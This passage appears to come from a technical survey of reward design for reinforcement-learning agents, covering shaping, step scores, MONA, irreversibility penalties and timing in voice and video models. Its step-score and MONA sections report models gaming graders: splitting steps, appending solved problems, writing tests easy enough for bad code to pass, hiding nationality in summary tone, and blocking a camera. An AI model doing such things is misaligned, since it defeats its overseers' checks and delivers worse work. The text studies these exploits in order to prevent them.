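$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

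The *potential* $\Phi$ is a number that the developer assigns to each situation, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. With no discount, the extra rewards over a whole run add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0),$$

because everything in between cancels. If $\Phi$ is zero at the end, every run from the same start receives the same extra amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the order of the policies stays the same. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that this zero is necessary in tasks of finite length. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is also essentially the only form of extra reward for moving between situations that is safe in every environment.

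Suppose $\Phi$ is 0 at the start, 0.8 after the translator guesses "met", 0.9 after it decides to wait, and 0 at the end. A guess receives 0.8 immediately and loses 0.8 at the end, when it also receives the usual reward of 1 or 0. If training adds up all the rewards that follow the guess, the total is still 1 or 0, so luck affects that total as much as before. Only later decisions benefit, because training now compares their results with 0.8.

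To credit the guess with 0.8 immediately, training has to give the next reward more weight than later ones. A wrong potential can then bias training, just as an inaccurate critic can bias PPO.

The extra rewards have even less effect if GRPO adds them into one score per attempt. All attempts in a group start from the same situation, so they receive the same $-\Phi(s_0)$, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the mean.

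Agent developers therefore tend to use the formula without the full guarantee. *PGPO* (2026) estimates potentials from groups of attempts that reached the same situation and turns the one-step differences into credit. In translation, it would have the same problem as GiGPO, because those attempts share the sentence's ending. *TACO* (2026) applies a similar difference to tool use but presents the theorem only as support for the design, because GRPO's normalisation breaks the exact guarantee. TRCA also uses a difference in potential, but its potential counts the conditions met so far and does not return to zero at the end, so an agent can keep that reward after failing the task.

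### Raising step scores without doing the work

Scoring each step can solve the problem of too little feedback, but it also gives the agent more to exploit. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes three ways models exploited step scores when a language model graded their solutions. Some split simple operations into many tiny steps, which raised the share of correct steps. When the reward was divided by the number of steps, others put the whole solution into one step. Some added a problem they had already solved to the end of their answer, and the scoring model gave full marks for that problem instead of the one it was meant to check.

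*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus given at every step can favour longer runs or delay the end of a task. An assistant that gets a small reward for each lookup has a reason to keep looking things up after it knows enough to book the meeting.

Taking the lowest step score instead of the sum removes this incentive. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that this change greatly reduced the gaming of process reward models. Suppose three sound steps score 0.9 each and an unconfirmed cancellation scores 0.1. Ten more harmless lookups at 0.9 would raise the sum from 2.8 to 11.8, but the minimum would stay at 0.1. However, if the scoring model wrongly gives a sound early guess 0.1, the mistake lowers the value of every step leading up to it.

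Fan and colleagues found a different problem in the simulated shop. Before training, the agent often chose the wrong product, so buying scored worse on average than searching or going back. Rewarding steps that scored above the overall average would have taught the agent to browse more and buy less. They instead compared purchases with other purchases and searches with other searches, and had the agent learn when to buy from the final score.

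The same approach would suit early commitments. A step score could compare guesses with each other, for example by how much evidence supported each, without rewarding or punishing guessing overall. The agent would then have to learn from the final score whether to guess or wait, so that score would still need the right threshold.

### Approval without seeing the outcome

A judge who knows how a run ended may blame a sound guess or praise a lucky one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method that doesn't use the outcome to judge earlier steps. They designed it to stop agents from using an early step to make a later reward easier to get. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow. In MONA, the agent learns to choose

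$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big[r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\big],$$

where $r^I$ is the action's immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's approval. The overseer estimates how useful the action will be later, without seeing what it led to.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests in the first step and for passing them in the second. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct tests that were so easy its bad programs could pass them. Its reward rose, but it did poorly on a separate set of high-quality tests. Training with MONA kept both rewards but did not count the second toward the first step. The model then scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs.

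In another experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey the nationality through the tone of the summary. For example, it described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions.

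The third experiment used a grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box so they could be rewarded for pushing in both, while the MONA agent pushed in a single box as intended.

Outcomes can still affect the reward through the approval. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the agent again learned to hide the nationality.

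The earlier advice to estimate the value of a guess from many sentences with similar openings applies when the agent can't influence the evidence. A translator can't change which verb the speaker will use, so an overseer can safely use past sentences to learn that "met" follows 80% of the time. But a booking assistant can influence whether the customer accepts its booking, so if approval depended on acceptance, the assistant could earn approval by steering the customer.

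With MONA, the agent can judge when to commit only as well as its overseer can. Suppose the translator has learned from a speaker's habits that "met" is 97% likely, but the overseer thinks it is 80% likely. Guessing is worth 0.97 and waiting 0.9, but the overseer approves of waiting, so the translator loses 0.07 each time. If the overseer is overconfident instead, the translator learns to guess too often, and the final scores never correct it.

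Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA may perform worse because it can't discover good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. They did not recommend it for the systems that existed in 2025. MONA also can't prevent an exploit that takes only one step, such as a message that wrongly convinces the overseer.

### Charging for irreversible actions

Penalties for irreversible actions discourage damage that the final score does not measure. Researchers developed the main formulas between 2018 and 2021 and tested them mostly in small simulated worlds.

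*Relative reachability*, from Krakovna and colleagues' *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), measures how many situations an action puts out of reach:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\; 0\big).$$

Here $s_t$ is the current situation, $s'_t$ is what it would have been if the agent had done nothing, and $S$ is the set of all situations. $R(x;s)$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $s$. Training subtracts a multiple of $d$ from the reward.

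The comparison with doing nothing matters. In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a person. If the penalty compares the world with its starting state, the agent has a reason to stop the person from eating the sushi, because eating is irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues' version avoided both this and needless irreversible actions, while simpler versions failed some of the tests.

The formula can still measure harm badly. Suppose an agent can delete files but not restore them, and each combination of remaining files counts as one situation. Deleting the first file puts half of all combinations out of reach, so the penalty is 1/2. The second deletion adds 1/4 and the third 1/8. Each deletion adds less to the penalty than the one before, although the user may miss the third file as much as the first.

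*Attainable utility preservation* instead asks how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The adjusted reward is

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{Z(s)}\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

where $Q_i$ is how well the agent could achieve extra goal $i$ after an action, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ adjusts its scale. Agents in small grids avoided side effects even when the researchers chose the extra goals at random. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later found in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) that one random goal was enough to prevent many side effects in SafeLife, a larger game based on Conway's Game of Life.

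Grinsztajn and colleagues' *There Is No Turning Back* (2021) estimates reversibility from experience. A model learns to predict which of two events happened first. If two events always come in the same order, the change between them is probably irreversible. The agent can then be penalized for actions that cause such changes or prevented from taking them. In simple tasks, the method produced agents that never failed and caused no side effects. It also helped in Sokoban, a puzzle where a box pushed into a corner may be stuck for good.

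All these penalties can make an agent too reluctant to act, because they don't depend on what the user wants. Sending the right email is as irreversible as sending the wrong one, so both receive the same penalty.

### Why a flat charge on guessing doesn't fix the threshold

A penalty that is the same for right and wrong guesses can't correct GRPO's distortion in the "met" example. Without repair, waiting is worth 0.9, so the agent should guess only when its chance of being right is above 0.9. GRPO lowers this threshold to 0.5 when the attempts differ only in whether they guess, because only the sign of the difference in their rewards counts.

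If every guess incurs a charge $c$, a right guess earns $1-c$ and a wrong one $-c$.

| Charge on every guess | Right guess | Wrong guess | Threshold with GRPO | Threshold without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | −0.15 | Never guesses | Never guesses |

If the charge is below 0.1, a right guess still scores more than waiting and a wrong one still scores less. The signs are unchanged, so the threshold stays at 0.5. At exactly 0.1, a right guess ties with waiting and a wrong one scores less, so training never favours guessing. Above 0.1, even a right guess scores less than the 0.9 for waiting, so training discourages all guessing. Charging only for wrong guesses also leaves the threshold at 0.5, because they already score less than waiting.

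When other decisions also affect the scores, a charge can move the threshold gradually, but the right charge depends on how much the scores vary. Suppose half of a large group guesses and the other decisions add independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.1. A charge of 0.078 then gives a threshold of about 0.90. The same charge gives 0.57 if the standard deviation falls to 0.01 and 0.97 if it rises to 0.5. Dropping the division is simpler, because the variation may shrink during training and the developer would have to keep adjusting the charge.

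### Asking, confirming and drafting

An agent that can ask doesn't have to choose between a risky guess and a long silence. Suppose it is about to take an irreversible action that is right with probability $p$. A right action earns 1 and a wrong one earns $-L$. Asking for confirmation costs $k$, and the user notices a mistake with probability $q$, after which the agent does the right thing. Confirming is worthwhile when

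$$q\,(1-p)\,(1+L) > k.$$

With $p = 0.95$, $q = 0.8$ and $k = 0.05$, if a mistake earns 0, the left side is 0.04 and the agent should go ahead without asking. If a mistake earns −9, the left side is 0.40 and the agent should confirm.

Too many confirmations can make users careless. If they approve requests without reading them and $q$ falls below 0.1, confirming is no longer worthwhile even for the action that could receive a reward of −9. An agent that confirms every small step may therefore leave the user less protected at a serious one.

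Adding the option to confirm doesn't fix the training method either. Confirming earns 0.95 if the user always notices mistakes, which is less than an unconfirmed action earns when it is right. If training uses only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, it favours skipping confirmation whenever $p$ is above 0.5, even when a mistake earns −9. A developer can avoid this by making the software require confirmation for certain actions, which the hosting company in the PocketOS case did not do.

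Questions can also help before the agent has a plan to confirm. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) simulates how a conversation might continue after each reply and rewards replies that lead to better conversations. This teaches the model to ask what the user wants instead of answering immediately. Its average task performance was 18.5% higher than the baselines'. In a study with 201 people, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and users spent 10.4% less time. Such a reward can teach the model to ask pointless questions if the simulated user answers more patiently than a real one.

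The agent can also start with a version that is easy to change, such as an unsent email or a separate copy of a file. If a wrong draft is still worth 0.98 after correction and waiting is worth 0.9, drafting immediately is better however uncertain the agent is. But the agent may treat its draft as settled, as the models in Laban and Hayashi's tests did with their early answers. The user may also accept a draft because it is already there.

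An agent can leave irreversible steps until last, as Hooper and colleagues' system does. This works poorly when the agent needs the result of such a step to continue, for example if it must pay a deposit before it can see which rooms are available. It can also leave the user with a long list of held actions to approve at once, where a wrong one is easy to miss.

### Teaching voice models when to speak

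*Full-duplex* voice models can listen and speak at the same time. When the user falls silent, the model has to decide whether the request is complete or the user is only pausing. A model that replies too soon may answer a request for 3 pm just before the user changes it to 4 pm.

Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, trained two full-duplex speech models on short clips of human conversation. Each clip contained a pause, the end of a turn, a moment for a brief "uh-huh", or an interruption, and each of these events had its own reward. During a pause, the model earned its reward by staying silent. At the end of a turn, it earned more for replying sooner. A language model also scored the content of replies after turns and interruptions.

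The next table shows results for Moshi, one of the two models. The first column of figures is the share of pauses, taken from real conversations, in which Moshi started talking at length.

| Training | Spoke during a pause | Delay after the user finished |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 53% | 0.16 s |
| All rewards | 42% | 0.12 s |
| Without the pause examples | 74% | 0.05 s |
| Without the end-of-turn examples | 29% | 0.30 s |

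With all the rewards, the model interrupted less and replied sooner, so it had become better at telling a pause from the end of a turn. Removing either kind of example improved one of these results and made the other much worse. Even the fully trained model spoke during 42% of pauses, which would be far too often for an agent that acts on what it has heard. *DuplexSLA* (2026) also found that openly available models handled pauses very badly when they hadn't been trained specifically to deal with them.

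All the attempts in a GRPO group respond to the same clip, so they all have the same ending, as in the "met" example. If the only choice were to speak or stay silent, training would favour speaking whenever the silence was more likely to be the end of a turn than a pause. That likelihood depends on how often training uses each kind of clip. Using more clips with pauses therefore makes the model more cautious, even if the developer only meant to balance the data.

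Rewards for timing can also damage what the model says. In *ASPIRin*, Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that ordinary reinforcement learning on timing caused severe repetition. They treat every word as "speaking" and train only the choice between speaking and silence. Ohashi and colleagues note that ASPIRin's content score still fell from 3.89 to 3.73, while their own model's score rose with the added reward for content. *HiPLEX* (2026) gives separate credit for when to speak and what to say. Compared with GRPO, it interrupted fewer pauses and gave replies of similar quality. *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that separate rewards for starting and stopping speech interfered little with each other.

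The reward model in *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (Chen, Ji et al., 2026) gives 1 only if both content and timing are acceptable, so replying quickly can't make up for bad content. HPO's quality threshold works similarly in translation. However, the dual-axis reward treats a rude interruption and an awkward silence as equally bad. The model was correct on 99% of synthetic conversations like those it trained on, but only 77% of real conversations between people and machines.

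An agent can have good timing in ordinary conversation and still miss other reasons to speak. *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (2026) tested whether voice models would speak up in response to false statements or hazards, and found that they generally did so only when asked. A model trained to stay silent during pauses may also learn to ignore a good reason to interrupt.

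### Replying while a video plays

In *MMDuet2*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about a video while it plays. After every frame or two, the model either replies or stays silent. The main reward is the score of the latest answer, averaged over the time when an answer is due, so nobody has to label the best moment to reply. Scores run from 0 to 4, and the model has a score of 0.5 until its first reply.

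Suppose an answer is due during a ten-second scene. A correct reply after two seconds earns

$$\frac{2 \times 0.5 + 8 \times 4}{10 \times 4} = 0.825.$$

The same reply after eight seconds earns 0.30. If the model guesses wrongly after two seconds and corrects itself after eight, it earns 0.225. Compared with waiting, an early guess gains 0.525 if right and loses 0.075 if wrong, so it raises the average reward whenever it has more than a one in eight chance of being right. Wang and colleagues argue that the model can't describe an event before seeing it, but it can guess what the cook in a video will add next.

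Three further rewards discourage repeated answers, replies at irrelevant times, and replies that begin by repeating an earlier one. None of them penalises a wrong guess made while an answer is due. With all four rewards, reinforcement learning raised the timing score on web videos from 37.6 to 53.3. Without the reward for staying silent at irrelevant times, the score reached 62.7, but the model gave 8.4 replies per video instead of 3.3. On longer first-person videos, this model replied at almost every opportunity, and the researchers could not finish the test.
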